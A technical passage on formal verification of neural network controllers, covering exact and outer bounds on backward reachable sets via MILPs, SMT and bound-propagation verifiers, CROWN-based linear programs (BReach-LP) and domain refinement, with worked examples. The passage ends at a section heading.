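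Bak and Tran divide the collision states into small polytopes and work backward one second at a time. Once the advisory is fixed, the aircraft's motion over that second is linear and reversible, so the candidate predecessors of each polytope form another polytope that can be computed exactly. To find which of these states would have led the system to issue that advisory, they divide the states into grid cells by relative position, heading and speed, and run the network once per cell for each previous advisory. They keep the cells where the network's advisory matches and repeat the procedure from there. The procedure ends when no predecessors remain or when one lies beyond the system's operating range. In the second case, a collision can develop from a valid starting point.

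This method assigns every state in a cell the advisory that the networks compute for one representative point. It only requires running the networks, so their size and architecture hardly matter. However, the original networks may give a different advisory elsewhere in the cell, so the analysis is exact only for a controller that first rounds its input to that point.

Suppose the scalar controller rounds x to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, before applying the network. At 0.75 the action changes from −1.5 to −2, and the system lands at −1.25, outside T. The backward reachable set becomes [−1, −0.5] ∪ [1, 1.5). This set omits 0.75, which the original controller sends into T, so a safety proof for the rounded controller would not cover the original. The proof would cover the real system if engineers also installed the rounding step.

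Collisions carry over more easily from the rounded system to the original, because one can replay them with the original networks. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, Bak and Tran had 1,267,200 starting pieces, and within a minute they found collisions that also occur in the original system. In one, the system turns the aircraft back into the path of an intruder it was already moving away from. When they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and refined the grid, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Just below that speed range, they found a real collision at 964 feet per second. In 150 million random simulations of the same kind of encounter, with changing relative altitudes, no collision occurred when the aircraft's own speed was above 343 feet per second.

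### When an exact set is worth computing

An exact set is both an outer and an inner bound, so it can be used for both obstacles and goals. If an obstacle's exact set overlaps the initial states, the danger is real. Exact sets are most useful for systems with a few state variables and controllers with tens of neurons, especially where an outer box causes false alarms, as it does for the double integrator. For larger systems and controllers, the amount of computation is hard to predict. Even deciding whether the set is empty is NP-complete, and Vincent and Schwager know of no accurate way to estimate the number of regions without enumerating them.

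The choice of representation also depends on what the analyst wants to do with the set. Checking a list of polytopes against a polytope of initial states requires solving one LP per polytope in the list, and the list can be long. For the taxiing aircraft, Vincent and Schwager needed 13,805 polyhedra to store the states from which it settles into steady motion, even after merging polyhedra at every step. A hybrid zonotope takes far less space to store, but the same check requires solving a MILP. Drawing the hybrid zonotope requires finding every setting of the binary factors that satisfies the equalities, which produces the long list of polytopes again. With 17 binary generators, there are 131,072 settings to consider.

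Simplifying the union makes the set inexact. In the scalar example, relaxing ζ to any value between −1 and 1 makes 0.75ζ + 0.25ξ cover all of [−1, 1], including the harmless states around 0. Finding the smallest box around a hybrid zonotope requires solving 2n MILPs, a minimization and a maximization for each coordinate. An analyst who needs only the box can pose those problems directly, without computing the pieces first.

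## Bounding the set with optimisation queries

The smallest box around a set depends only on the lowest and highest values that each coordinate takes in the set. If a solver proves only a loose limit on one of these values, the resulting box still contains the set.

### From a query to a half-space

Let c be a vector with one entry per state variable, which picks out a direction in the state space. (To free the letter, write the linear dynamics as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + d.) The optimisation query for this direction is

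minimise c·x subject to x ∈ D and f(x) ∈ T

The states that satisfy the constraints are exactly those in the backward reachable set. If μ is the true minimum of c·x over this set, then c·x ≥ μ for every state in it. If a solver proves only that μ ≥ m, then c·x ≥ μ ≥ m, so the half-space c·x ≥ m also contains the whole set. A weaker bound moves the boundary outward and admits more harmless states, but the half-space still contains every dangerous one. Kotha and colleagues build their outer bounds from such half-spaces.

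Any error in the computed bound must put it below μ. A program that searches for low values of c·x and stops early returns a number at or above μ, so a half-space based on that number may cut off part of the set.

The query with c = (1, 0, …, 0) gives a lower limit on the first coordinate, x₁, and the query with c = (−1, 0, …, 0) gives an upper limit, because the maximum of x₁ is the negative of the minimum of −x₁. Two queries per coordinate give a box, so the double integrator needs 4 queries and a quadrotor with six state variables needs 12.

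Queries in other directions can bound slanted sets more tightly. For the diagonal strip of points in the unit square whose coordinates differ by at most 0.01, the four coordinate queries return the whole square. Queries in the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have the minimum −0.01, and adding their half-spaces reduces the area of the bound from 1 to about 0.02. Adding both queries for every pair of coordinates brings the total, including the box queries, to n² + n for n state variables, which is 6 for two variables and 42 for six.

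As the analyst adds directions, the polytope can approach the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every piece. It cannot become smaller than the hull, because any half-space that contains two states also contains the segment between them.

A safety proof may need far fewer queries. If the initial states in the scalar example are [1.2, 1.5], the limit x ≤ 1 alone excludes them. If a query has no solution, the backward reachable set is empty and no state in D enters T. An analyst who cares about only one region of initial states can use that region as D and check whether any solution exists. The result covers only that region, but the analyst can reuse a bound over a larger D when the initial states change.

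### The exact query as a MILP

If D and T are polytopes and the dynamics are linear, only the ReLUs keep the query from being an LP. Let s be a neuron's input and z its output, and suppose that l ≤ s ≤ u for every state in D, with l < 0 < u. The standard encoding uses one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the inequalities z ≥ s and z ≤ s give z = s, and z ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If δ = 0, the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 give z = 0, and z ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. A neuron whose input never changes sign over D needs no δ, because z = s if l ≥ 0 and z = 0 if u ≤ 0.

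The MILP's constraints are these inequalities for every neuron, the linear equations that connect the layers, the dynamics, and the inequalities for D and T. The double integrator's controller has 10 hidden neurons, so its MILP has at most 10 binary variables. A new direction changes only the objective, so all the queries use the same constraints.

For the scalar example, with l = −3 and u = 2, the lower limit of the box comes from this problem:

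minimise x subject to

- −3 ≤ x ≤ 2
- z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ 2δ and z ≤ x + 3(1 − δ)
- −1 ≤ x − 2z ≤ −0.5
- δ = 0 or δ = 1

Setting δ = 0 forces z = 0 and leaves x in [−1, −0.5]. Setting δ = 1 forces z = x and leaves x in [0.5, 1]. The minimum of x is therefore −1 and the maximum is 1, so the smallest box containing both intervals is [−1, 1]. This box includes every state between −0.5 and 0.5, although none of them enters T. A one-dimensional state space has only two directions, so adding half-spaces cannot exclude these states.

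A query with a different objective can find the gap. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, consider how to find the smallest change to an input x₀ that produces an unwanted output. They measure the change by the largest difference in any coordinate. For a backward reachable set, this is the distance from a chosen state x₀ to the nearest state that enters T, so every closer state is safe. In the scalar example, the distance from x₀ = 0 is 0.5, and removing the open interval (−0.5, 0.5) from the box leaves exactly the backward reachable set. The query is still a MILP, because one extra variable t and the linear inequalities −t ≤ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ ≤ t express the distance. However, the analyst has to guess a good centre x₀, and the remaining set is no longer convex.

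### Why tight limits on the neurons matter

The encoding is valid only if l and u are true bounds on the neuron's input. Suppose someone sets u = 0.9 in the scalar example, although the input reaches 2. With δ = 1, the constraints allow only x ≤ 0.9, so the maximum drops from 1 to 0.9. The box then omits the states between 0.9 and 1, all of which enter T.

Valid but loose limits do not change the exact optimum, but they make it harder to find. A MILP solver uses branch and bound. It first solves the LP relaxation, then fixes one δ to 0 and to 1 in turn, solves the two resulting LPs, and repeats this within each branch. It discards a branch when the LP has no solution or when its bound shows that the branch cannot improve on the best solution so far. This works well when the LPs are close to the exact problem.

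For one neuron, letting δ vary freely between 0 and 1 amounts to replacing the ReLU by

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle in the plane of s and z, with area −lu/2. The area is 3 when l = −3 and u = 2, and 300 when l = −30 and u = 20.

In the scalar example, the first LP already gives −1 and 1, so no branching is needed. The target T = [−3, −2.5] shows the effect of loose limits. The states between 2.5 and 3 also map into T but lie outside D, so the backward reachable set is [−3, −2.5]. With the limits −3 and 2, the first LP gives x ≤ −0.5. With −30 and 20, it gives x ≤ 2, which is no better than D. Branching corrects both results, since δ = 0 gives a maximum of −2.5 and δ = 1 has no solution. This requires only two small LPs for one neuron. With dozens of neurons, loose limits can make the solver explore a large part of a tree that doubles in size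 with every neuron.

Tight limits also remove binary variables. If a better calculation lowers the upper limit on a neuron's input from 0.1 to −0.1, the neuron is always off and the number of possible on/off settings halves.

Interval propagation gives valid limits with almost no computation, but they tend to widen from layer to layer. Two optimisation queries per neuron would give the exact limits, but could take more computation than the original problem. Practical tools compromise between the two. Strong and colleagues describe MIPVerify, a verifier that encodes the network as a MILP and tightens the limits progressively. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes tight limits by propagating bounds through the network and then, for smaller networks, uses them in a MILP. The dual method INVPROP can tighten the limits further by considering only the states that enter T.

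### Stopping the solver early

A MILP solver can still give a safe bound if it is stopped early. While minimising, it keeps the lowest value of any solution found so far, which is at or above μ, and a proved lower bound on μ. In AIMMS, a commercial modelling system, the *BestBound* attribute holds the proved bound during the search. If the solver has found a solution with c·x = 4 and proved the bound 3.2 when time runs out, the safe half-space is c·x ≥ 3.2. The half-space c·x ≥ 4 would be safe only if the solver had already found the best solution.

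Akinwande and colleagues follow this rule in *FABRIC*. They solve one minimisation and one maximisation per coordinate with the solver Gurobi, limit each call to 900 seconds when computing outer boxes, and report only certified bounds on the objective. An interrupted call therefore makes the box larger than necessary, but the box still contains the set.

### Asking a verifier that only answers yes or no

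Many verifiers can determine whether some input satisfies given conditions, but cannot minimise a function. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer describe the queries that off-the-shelf tools accept. Each query consists of linear conditions on the input, all of which must hold, and a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Each alternative is a set of linear conditions that may involve both inputs and outputs. The conditions describe unsafe states, so an answer of "no" proves safety.

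To use such a tool, the analyst first needs a network that computes the next state and not just the control input. The two-neuron form of the scalar example already does this, by shifting the state so that it can pass through a ReLU. For any linear dynamics and a box D with lower limits x_min, the layers become:

1. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(W⁰x + b⁰) as before, and also ReLU(x − x_min).
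2. Every later hidden layer computes its usual outputs and passes x − x_min through another ReLU.
3. The last layer computes BWᴹzᴹ + A(x − x_min) + Bbᴹ + Ax_min + d.

The last expression equals Ax + Bπ(x) + d, the next state. For the double integrator, each hidden layer grows from 5 neurons to 7. The four extra neurons are always active inside D, so they add no cases for the verifier to split.

To find an upper limit on c·x, the analyst chooses a number b and asks:

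Is there a state x in D with c·x ≥ b and f(x) in T?

If the answer is no, every state in the backward reachable set satisfies c·x < b, and b becomes the certified upper bound. If the answer is yes, the verifier has found a witness, which is a state with c·x ≥ b that enters T. The value of c·x at the witness is then a lower bound on the true maximum. The next query uses a b halfway between the upper and lower bounds, a procedure called bisection.

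In the scalar example, suppose the analyst starts with the interval [0, 2] for the maximum. The upper end comes from D, and the lower end is valid because a simulation shows that the state 0.75 enters T.

| b | Does any x ≥ b in D enter T? | Interval for the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, x = 1 | [1, 2] |
| 1.5 | no | [1, 1.5] |
| 1.25 | no | [1, 1.25] |
| 1.125 | no | [1, 1.125] |

Four queries certify x ≤ 1.125, while the true maximum is 1. Only the "no" answers tightened the certified bound. The "yes" at b = 1 raised the lower end of the interval, which shows how much the certified bound could still improve but doesn't change it. That answer also depends on a single state at the edge of T, where a rounding error could change it.

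If the verifier times out, neither end of the interval changes. The analyst can then try a larger b, which leaves a smaller region to search, and accept a looser bound if the verifier succeeds.

Each answered query halves the interval, so reducing a width of 2 to below 0.001 takes 11 queries. A box for the double integrator needs four such searches, or 44 queries if every interval starts with width 2. Strong and colleagues object that these queries take a lot of computation and repeat work. In the example, the "no" at 1.25 ruled out all states with c·x from 1.25 to 2, but the query at 1.125 searches them again. The analyst can avoid this by adding the condition c·x ≤ 1.25 to the later query. Strong and colleagues also mention running several queries in parallel on separate intervals.

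### What different verifiers return

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. The best-known one for neural networks is Marabou, which *Marabou 2.0* (2024) says began as a reimplementation of the Reluplex algorithm. Reluplex replaces each undecided ReLU with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s and solves the resulting LP. If the LP has no solution, neither does the exact problem in that branch. If the LP's solution also satisfies the real ReLUs, it is a witness. Otherwise, Reluplex adjusts the solution or splits the problem by fixing one neuron to be on or off. When it finishes, the user has a witness or a proof that none exists, but if it times out, the user has no bound.

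Strong and colleagues extended this search to optimisation. Their tool, MarabouOpt, gives each LP an objective and keeps searching after it finds a witness, discarding branches whose LP bound is worse than the best witness so far. It can constrain inputs and outputs in the same problem, so it covers the backward query directly. On the scalar example, the first LP for the maximum returns x = 1 and z = 1. These values satisfy the exact ReLU constraint, so the search ends without a split. On their own benchmarks, MarabouOpt and MIPVerify had complementary strengths, and neither was always faster.

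Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A query in the competition describes a violation of a property, so "unsat" means that a tool has proved the property, and "sat" means that it has found a counterexample. In the backward problem, "unsat" certifies the bound b.

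An outer bound is therefore only as trustworthy as the verifier's "unsat" results. The competition has no direct check on these results because the correct answer is usually unknown. When tools return different results, the one that returns "sat" must supply a valid counterexample, so a false "unsat" is exposed only if another tool finds one. A wrong result loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. One entrant, SobolBox, returns "unsat" when limits estimated from samples exclude a violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, so they cannot certify a half-space, though they may be useful for testing.

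Two other entrants, CORA and NNV, compute more than a yes-or-no result. CORA repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs, and NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks. If the network includes the dynamics and T is the unsafe output region, CORA's enclosure is an outer bound on the backward reachable set, and NNV's complete set of counterexamples is exactly the backward reachable set.

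α,β-CROWN won the competition. It bounds the network's output by propagating linear bounds on a graphics processor, splits the problem where the bounds are inconclusive, and treats many parts at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it for control problems. The input region must be a box, but the function can be any composition of supported operations, including one that adds the state to a network's output. The closed-loop map can therefore be written as ordinary PyTorch code, without extra neurons to copy the state. For a slanted direction, the code can return c·x as an additional output.

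The tutorial describes four ways to query the tool, and they suit the backward problem to different degrees.

The bound computation mode works forward from a box of states and returns certified limits on the next state. It can also return affine bounds, which an LP can combine with the target set. By default it refines the limits for up to 360 seconds, but the user can stop it sooner.

The verification mode can certify a bound b if the user states the query as a property to prove. In the scalar example, the property for b = 1.125 is that every x in [1.125, 2] satisfies f(x) < −1 or f(x) > −0.5. For a target with more faces, the property has one alternative for each inequality that defines T. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and the certified bound changes only if the result is "verified".

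The optimisation mode matches the backward query most closely. It minimises or maximises a linear expression under constraints on both the inputs and the outputs. Li and colleagues use it to choose a control input that minimises a cost while keeping one coordinate of the next state below 2. But the documented result is the best value found and the input that achieves it. In a minimisation, this value is at or above the true minimum, so it cannot serve as the certified bound m. The search uses certified lower bounds internally, and a small gap between them and the best value would prove that value nearly optimal, but the tutorial's examples print only the value and the input.

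The fourth mode imitates the interface of dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas. It takes all the constraints as one formula and checks whether they can all be satisfied at once, up to a numerical tolerance. The tutorial's example is a short formula with sines and cosines, not a neural network.

| Tool | Result if it finishes | Result if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | a witness, or proof that none exists | no bound |
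| MILP solver | the optimum and a state that attains it | the best state found, if any, and a certified bound |
| α,β-CROWN, verification | the property proved or falsified | "unknown" |
| α,β-CROWN, bound computation | certified limits on the outputs | certified but looser limits |
| α,β-CROWN, optimisation | the best value found and its input | the best value found so far and its input |

For a small controller with linear dynamics, a MILP solver is the simplest choice, because it accepts the backward query directly and returns a usable bound even after a timeout. With α,β-CROWN, it works well to optimise first and then verify the result. In the scalar example, maximising x gives a value close to 1. The user then adds a small margin and uses the verifier to prove that no state in [1.01, 2] enters T. One successful proof certifies x < 1.01, whereas bisection from [0, 2] needs eight queries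 for the same precision. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the optimiser missed a higher value, and the user repeats the step from the counterexample.

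## Linear programs built from affine bounds on the controller

A MILP query needs a 0–1 variable for every neuron that can be either on or off, and searching over their values can take too long. A faster method leaves the neurons out of the optimisation problem. It first computes two affine functions of the state that bound the controller's output from below and above, and then allows any control input between them. Each query becomes an LP whose only variables are the state and the control input, whatever the size of the network. For the double integrator, these variables are the position, velocity and acceleration.

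BReach-LP, an algorithm from the 2022 conference paper by Rober and colleagues, builds linear programs from affine bounds on the controller. It gets these bounds from CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

### How CROWN bounds a network

Take one neuron with input s and output ReLU(s), and suppose that l ≤ s ≤ r throughout some region of states, with l < 0 < r. (The upper limit is r here because u is the control input.) CROWN places the neuron's output between two lines:

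as ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ r(s − l)/(r − l), where 0 ≤ a ≤ 1

The upper line is the chord that joins the points (l, 0) and (r, r) on the graph of ReLU. Because ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above the chord between them. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope a from 0 to 1, because a·s is at most s when s is positive and at most 0 when s is negative. A neuron whose input never changes sign in the region needs no bounding lines.

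The area between the lower line and the graph of ReLU is

(al² + (1 − a)r²)/2

This expression is linear in a, so its minimum is at a = 0 or a = 1. CROWN's adaptive rule therefore sets a = 1 if r ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. On two large image classifiers, the adaptive rule increased the largest image change that the method could certify as harmless by 19 to 26%, but roughly doubled the computing time.

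Now suppose that a controller with one hidden layer computes π(x) = w·z + e, where zᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ) and s = Wx + b. For a lower bound on π(x), CROWN replaces zᵢ with its lower line if the weight wᵢ is positive. If wᵢ is negative, it uses the chord, because a larger zᵢ then makes the product smaller:

π(x) ≥ Σ₊ wᵢaᵢsᵢ + Σ₋ wᵢrᵢ(sᵢ − lᵢ)/(rᵢ − lᵢ) + e

Here Σ₊ sums over the neurons with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. Swapping the two lines gives the upper bound. Substituting s = Wx + b turns each bound into an affine function of the state.

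In a deeper network, s depends on the outputs of the previous layer, so the substitution produces another weighted sum of ReLUs. CROWN adds up the weights on each ReLU, uses the sign of the total to choose its line, and repeats the substitution until the only variable left is x.

Working back to x preserves information that interval propagation loses. Consider a second-layer neuron with input ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 2. Interval propagation puts the first term in [0, 3] and the second in [0, 2], so the difference could be anything from −2 to 3, and the neuron could be on or off. CROWN instead bounds each term as a function of x. ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1, and ReLU(x) lies between x and (2/3)(x + 1), so the difference lies between (x + 1)/3 and 1. The lower bound is never negative for these x, so the neuron stays on and needs no approximation.

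CROWN needs l and r before it can construct a neuron's bounding lines. It computes l and r layer by layer, starting from the input side and repeating the full backward substitution each time. For m layers of n neurons each, the amount of computation is proportional to m²n³. In 2018, a network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core, so a controller with 20 neurons takes little time.

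For a region R, the final result is a pair of affine bounds:

Φx + φ ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + ψ for every x in R

The matrices Φ and Ψ have one row per control input. The bounds hold only inside R. For example, the chord (2/3)(x + 1) equals −4/3 at x = −3, where ReLU(x) is 0, so it is not an upper bound there.

### The one-step algorithm

CROWN needs a region before it can bound anything, but the region that contains the dangerous states is what the analyst is trying to find. Rober and colleagues get around this by starting from the any-control set, which does not depend on the network. With linear dynamics x⁺ = Ax + Bu + d and allowed inputs U, the algorithm has three steps:

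1. Put a box R around the any-control set. For each coordinate xₖ, solve two LPs that minimise and maximise xₖ subject to x ∈ D, u ∈ U and Ax + Bu + d ∈ T.
2. Run CROWN on the controller over R to obtain Φ, φ, Ψ and ψ.
3. For each coordinate xₖ, minimise and maximise xₖ subject to x ∈ R, Φx + φ ≤ u ≤ Ψx + ψ and Ax + Bu + d ∈ T. The results are the sides of the outer box.

Any other tool that produces affine bounds can replace CROWN. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, so the algorithm, unlike the MILP encoding, isn't limited to ReLU controllers.

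In the scalar example, U = [−4, 0] and the any-control box within D is R = [−1, 2]. The neuron's input is x, so l = −1 and r = 2. The chord is (2/3)(x + 1), and the adaptive rule gives the lower line slope 1. The controller multiplies the neuron's output by −2, which swaps the two lines:

−(4/3)(x + 1) ≤ u ≤ −2x

Adding x to every part gives the next states that the LP allows:

−x/3 − 4/3 ≤ x⁺ ≤ −x

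Some value in this range must lie in T = [−1, −0.5]. The upper end must therefore be at least −1, which requires x ≤ 1. The lower end must be at most −0.5, which requires x ≥ −2.5 and so excludes nothing in R. The LPs return [−1, 1], the smallest interval that contains both pieces of the backward reachable set.

The result can be looser. If T is [−3, −2.5], the exact set within D is also [−3, −2.5]. The any-control box is [−3, 1.5], the chord is (x + 3)/3, and the rule now gives slope 0. The next state can then be anything from x/3 − 2 to x, so the LPs return [−3, −1.5], an interval three times as long as the exact set. At x = −1.5 the LP solution uses u = −1, although the real controller outputs u = 0 there.

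### Why the box contains every dangerous state

The lemma behind the algorithm applies when D, U and T are polytopes and the network's output stays in U for every state in D. The box from the third step then contains the whole backward reachable set:

{x ∈ D : f(x) ∈ T} ⊆ {x ∈ R : Ax + Bu + d ∈ T for some u with Φx + φ ≤ u ≤ Ψx + ψ} ⊆ outer box

To see why the first inclusion holds, take any state x that the controller sends into T. The action π(x) belongs to U, so x belongs to the any-control set and therefore to R. CROWN's bounds hold on R, so π(x) lies between their values at x. Since this action leads to T, choosing u = π(x) shows that x belongs to the middle set.

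The second inclusion holds because the LPs minimise and maximise each coordinate over this middle set, so every state in the set lies within the resulting bounds.

The proof in the conference paper omits the condition x ∈ R from the middle set. Without it, the middle set in the scalar example is [−2.5, 1], which the computed box [−1, 1] does not contain. The lemma is still correct because the LPs include the condition.

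The two inclusions also show where the bound becomes loose. The middle set can contain harmless states because the LP allows actions that the network never outputs. In the scalar example, the LP allows u = −0.75 at x = 0, where the controller applies 0. With linear dynamics the middle set is also convex, so it fills any gap between separate pieces of the exact set. The outer box adds the space between its corners and the middle set. In their longer article, Rober and colleagues identify the relaxation of the network and the box shape as the two sources of error for linear systems.

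### Keeping the whole triangle

CROWN's lower line replaces the two inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s with the single inequality z ≥ a·s. The triangle relaxation, which is the LP relaxation of the standard MILP encoding, keeps both inequalities and the chord, so it doesn't require choosing a slope a. Ehlers proposed it in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017).

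If both methods use the same limits l and r, the triangle never gives a looser result, because z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s together imply z ≥ a·s. The scalar example shows how much the choice of slope can matter. The table gives the intervals that the LPs return when the analyst builds the lines over the any-control box, and when the analyst skips the first step and builds them over all of D.

| Lower bound on the neuron | Over R = [−1, 2] | Over D = [−3, 2] |
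|---|---|---|
| slope 0 | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| slope of the chord, as in Fast-Lin | [−1, 2] | [−3, 2] |
| slope 1 | [−1, 1] | [−3, 1] |
| triangle: both inequalities | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |

Over D, slope 0 gives the correct lower limit and slope 1 gives the correct upper limit, but no single slope gives both. The adaptive rule chooses slope 0 there, because r = 2 is less than |l| = 3, and the result is no better than the any-control box. Over the smaller region R, the rule switches to slope 1 and the LPs give the tightest interval. This was partly luck, because the rule minimises an area without using the target. An analyst who suspects a bad choice can run the LPs once with each slope and intersect the boxes, since every valid slope gives a valid outer bound.

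Repeating the input limits in the third step can also tighten the bounds. The published LPs leave them out, but adding u ≤ 0 to the slope-1 LPs over D raises the lower limit from −3 to −1. The improvement is this large because u = −2z in this example, so u ≤ 0 is equivalent to the missing inequality z ≥ 0. In a larger network, limits on the output constrain neurons deep inside much less.

The triangle's disadvantage is that each undecided neuron adds a variable and three inequalities to every LP. For a controller with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, two state variables and two control inputs, the affine bounds give an LP with 4 variables. The triangle can raise this to 24, with up to 60 inequalities for the neurons. That is still a small LP, but the difference grows with the size of the network and the number of LPs. Zhang and colleagues found that, on small image classifiers, solving an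 LP for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN.

Solving the triangle relaxation exactly often gains little for image classifiers. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to find its exact optimum, and the certified margins were only slightly larger than those from a much faster method. The smallest adversarial image changes found by an attack were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified margins, so much of the looseness may come from the triangle relaxation itself. The paper also proves that a large family of dual methods cannot do better than this relaxation.

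These results may not carry over directly to backward analysis, where the controllers are smaller, the regions are much wider, and the LP includes a target set. As the scalar example shows, a single slope can lose the bound on one side of the box under those conditions.

The triangle is not the tightest possible relaxation of one neuron either, because it treats the output as a function of the sum s alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation by treating the output as a function of the separate inputs that make up the sum. Its fast algorithm considers one neuron at a time, yet it proved more properties than any method limited by the triangle could.

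### The ground robot at the decision boundary

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-LP on the problem that motivates backward analysis, a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side. The state is the robot's position in the plane and the control input is its velocity, so each one-second step gives x⁺ = x + u. The obstacle is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. In the longer article, the initial states form a square of side 1 centred at (−5, 0), directly left of the obstacle.

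The controller has two hidden layers of 10 neurons each and was trained on 100,000 examples of a velocity field that steers the robot upward above the horizontal axis and downward below it. On the axis, the field stops the robot 2 units from the obstacle's centre. Both velocity components stay between −1 and 1.

The forward analysis used Reach-LP, which Everett and colleagues presented in the 2021 article. Reach-LP relies on the same CROWN bounds, and it divided the initial states into a 4×4 grid. When all the initial states lay above the axis, its boxes followed the trajectories closely and proved the robot safe. When the initial states straddled the axis, the boxes grew to cover both routes and the obstacle between them. The computation took 0.5 seconds and could not certify safety.

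BReach-LP worked backward from the obstacle over the same nine steps. It also used a 4×4 grid, but applied it to the any-control box. It ran CROWN and the final LPs separately in each cell and used the resulting outer bound as the target for the step before. None of the nine bounds intersected the set of initial states, so BReach-LP certified the robot as safe, taking 2.35 seconds.

This result depended on the affine bounds on the controller. If any velocity in [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] were possible, the dangerous square would grow by 1 unit in every direction at each step. After four steps it would be [−5, 5] × [−5, 5], which overlaps the initial states.

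The researchers also trained a faulty controller that steers some states toward the obstacle. ReBReach-LP, their refined version of the algorithm, computed bounds for the fifth and sixth steps that overlapped the initial states, so it correctly did not certify the system. Simulated trajectories hit the obstacle after six seconds.

The comparison shows that one forward tool failed with one grid, which doesn't establish a general limit on forward analysis. A ReLU controller is continuous, so a small enough piece of the initial set stays small over nine steps, even if it straddles the axis. If no trajectory touches the obstacle, a fine enough grid would let the forward method prove safety, although the number of pieces required is a practical problem.

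Forward tools have also improved since 2022. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a verifier that combines branch and bound with linear bounds carried from one time step to the next. Unlike separate boxes, these bounds preserve relationships between coordinates and between time steps.

### What has replaced the 2022 algorithm

The same group soon replaced BReach-LP with HyBReach-LP. In their longer article, Rober and colleagues used 12 cells, placed where the bound was loosest, instead of 16 equal ones, and certified the robot in 2.0 seconds. In *DRIP*, Everett and colleagues repeatedly shrank the region over which CROWN bounds the system and replaced boxes with polytopes. Kotha and colleagues then used the target set to tighten the bounds on the neurons.

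In *FABRIC*, Akinwande and colleagues now handle nonlinear systems with MILPs that encode the ReLUs exactly, so only the dynamics have to be approximated. In their short precursor paper from January 2026, they wrote that no scalable algorithm solved the backward problem directly.

CROWN is still used, including during training. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained controllers with a penalty on the volume of the forward boxes that CROWN computes. They compared a strong and a weak penalty on a simulated vehicle controlled through its speed and turning rate. The two controllers drove the vehicle almost identically, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the one trained with the strong penalty. The looseness of an affine bound therefore depends on the controller as well as the verifier, and an engineer who can retrain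 the network can tighten the bound that way.

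## Shrinking and splitting the region over which the network is bounded

CROWN's affine bounds hold over a whole region of states, and they get looser as the region grows. If a neuron's input ranges from l to r, with l < 0 < r, the chord lies furthest above the ReLU at input 0, where the gap is −lr/(r − l). In the scalar example, this gap is 0.5 over [−1, 1], 1.2 over D = [−3, 2] and 12 over [−30, 20]. In a deep network, loose bounds on one layer widen the limits l and r in the next, so the looseness builds up. Shrinking the region can also remove the gap, if the neuron then stays on or off throughout the region.

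The any-control box is computed without using the controller, so it is often much too large. For the double integrator with the obstacle [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25], the box has an area of 5, 20 times that of the obstacle. Affine bounds on the controller over this box must hold at many states from which the system does not enter the obstacle in one step, so the LPs built on them give loose bounds on the backward reachable set.

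### Domain refinement

An outer bound contains every dangerous state, so it can serve as the region for another round of the same computation. Everett and colleagues introduced this domain refinement for neural network controllers in *DRIP*. In the scalar example, starting from D and ignoring the control limits, the rounds are:

| Region | Slope of the lower line | Next states the LP allows | New outer bound |
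|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 2] | 0 | 0.2x − 2.4 to x | [−1, 2] |
| [−1, 2] | 1 | −x/3 − 4/3 to −x | [−1, 1] |
| [−1, 1] | 1 | −1 to −x | [−1, 1] |

Over D, the largest allowed next state is x, which must be at least −1 to reach T. The second round repeats the earlier calculation over the any-control box, which is also [−1, 2]. Starting from [−30, 20], the first round gives [−1, 20] and the second gives [−1, 1], so the large starting region does not loosen the final bound.

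To prove that refinement is safe in general, let S be the backward reachable set and R₀ the starting region. Let Rᵢ₊₁ be the box that the LPs return when CROWN bounds the controller over Rᵢ and the LPs include the constraint x ∈ Rᵢ. If R₀ contains S, then for every i

S ⊆ Rᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Rᵢ

The proof is by induction. R₀ = D contains S by definition, and the any-control box contains S if the network's outputs stay within the control limits. Suppose that Rᵢ contains S. The affine bounds then hold at every state in S, so the earlier proof for BReach-LP applies with Rᵢ in place of the any-control box, and Rᵢ₊₁ contains S. It is also contained in Rᵢ, because the LPs are constrained to Rᵢ and Rᵢ is a box.

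The LPs need the constraint x ∈ Rᵢ because new affine bounds over a smaller region may have different slopes and can therefore be looser in places. Without the constraint, the second round in the table would lose the lower limit of −1 from the first round.

### Why refinement can stall

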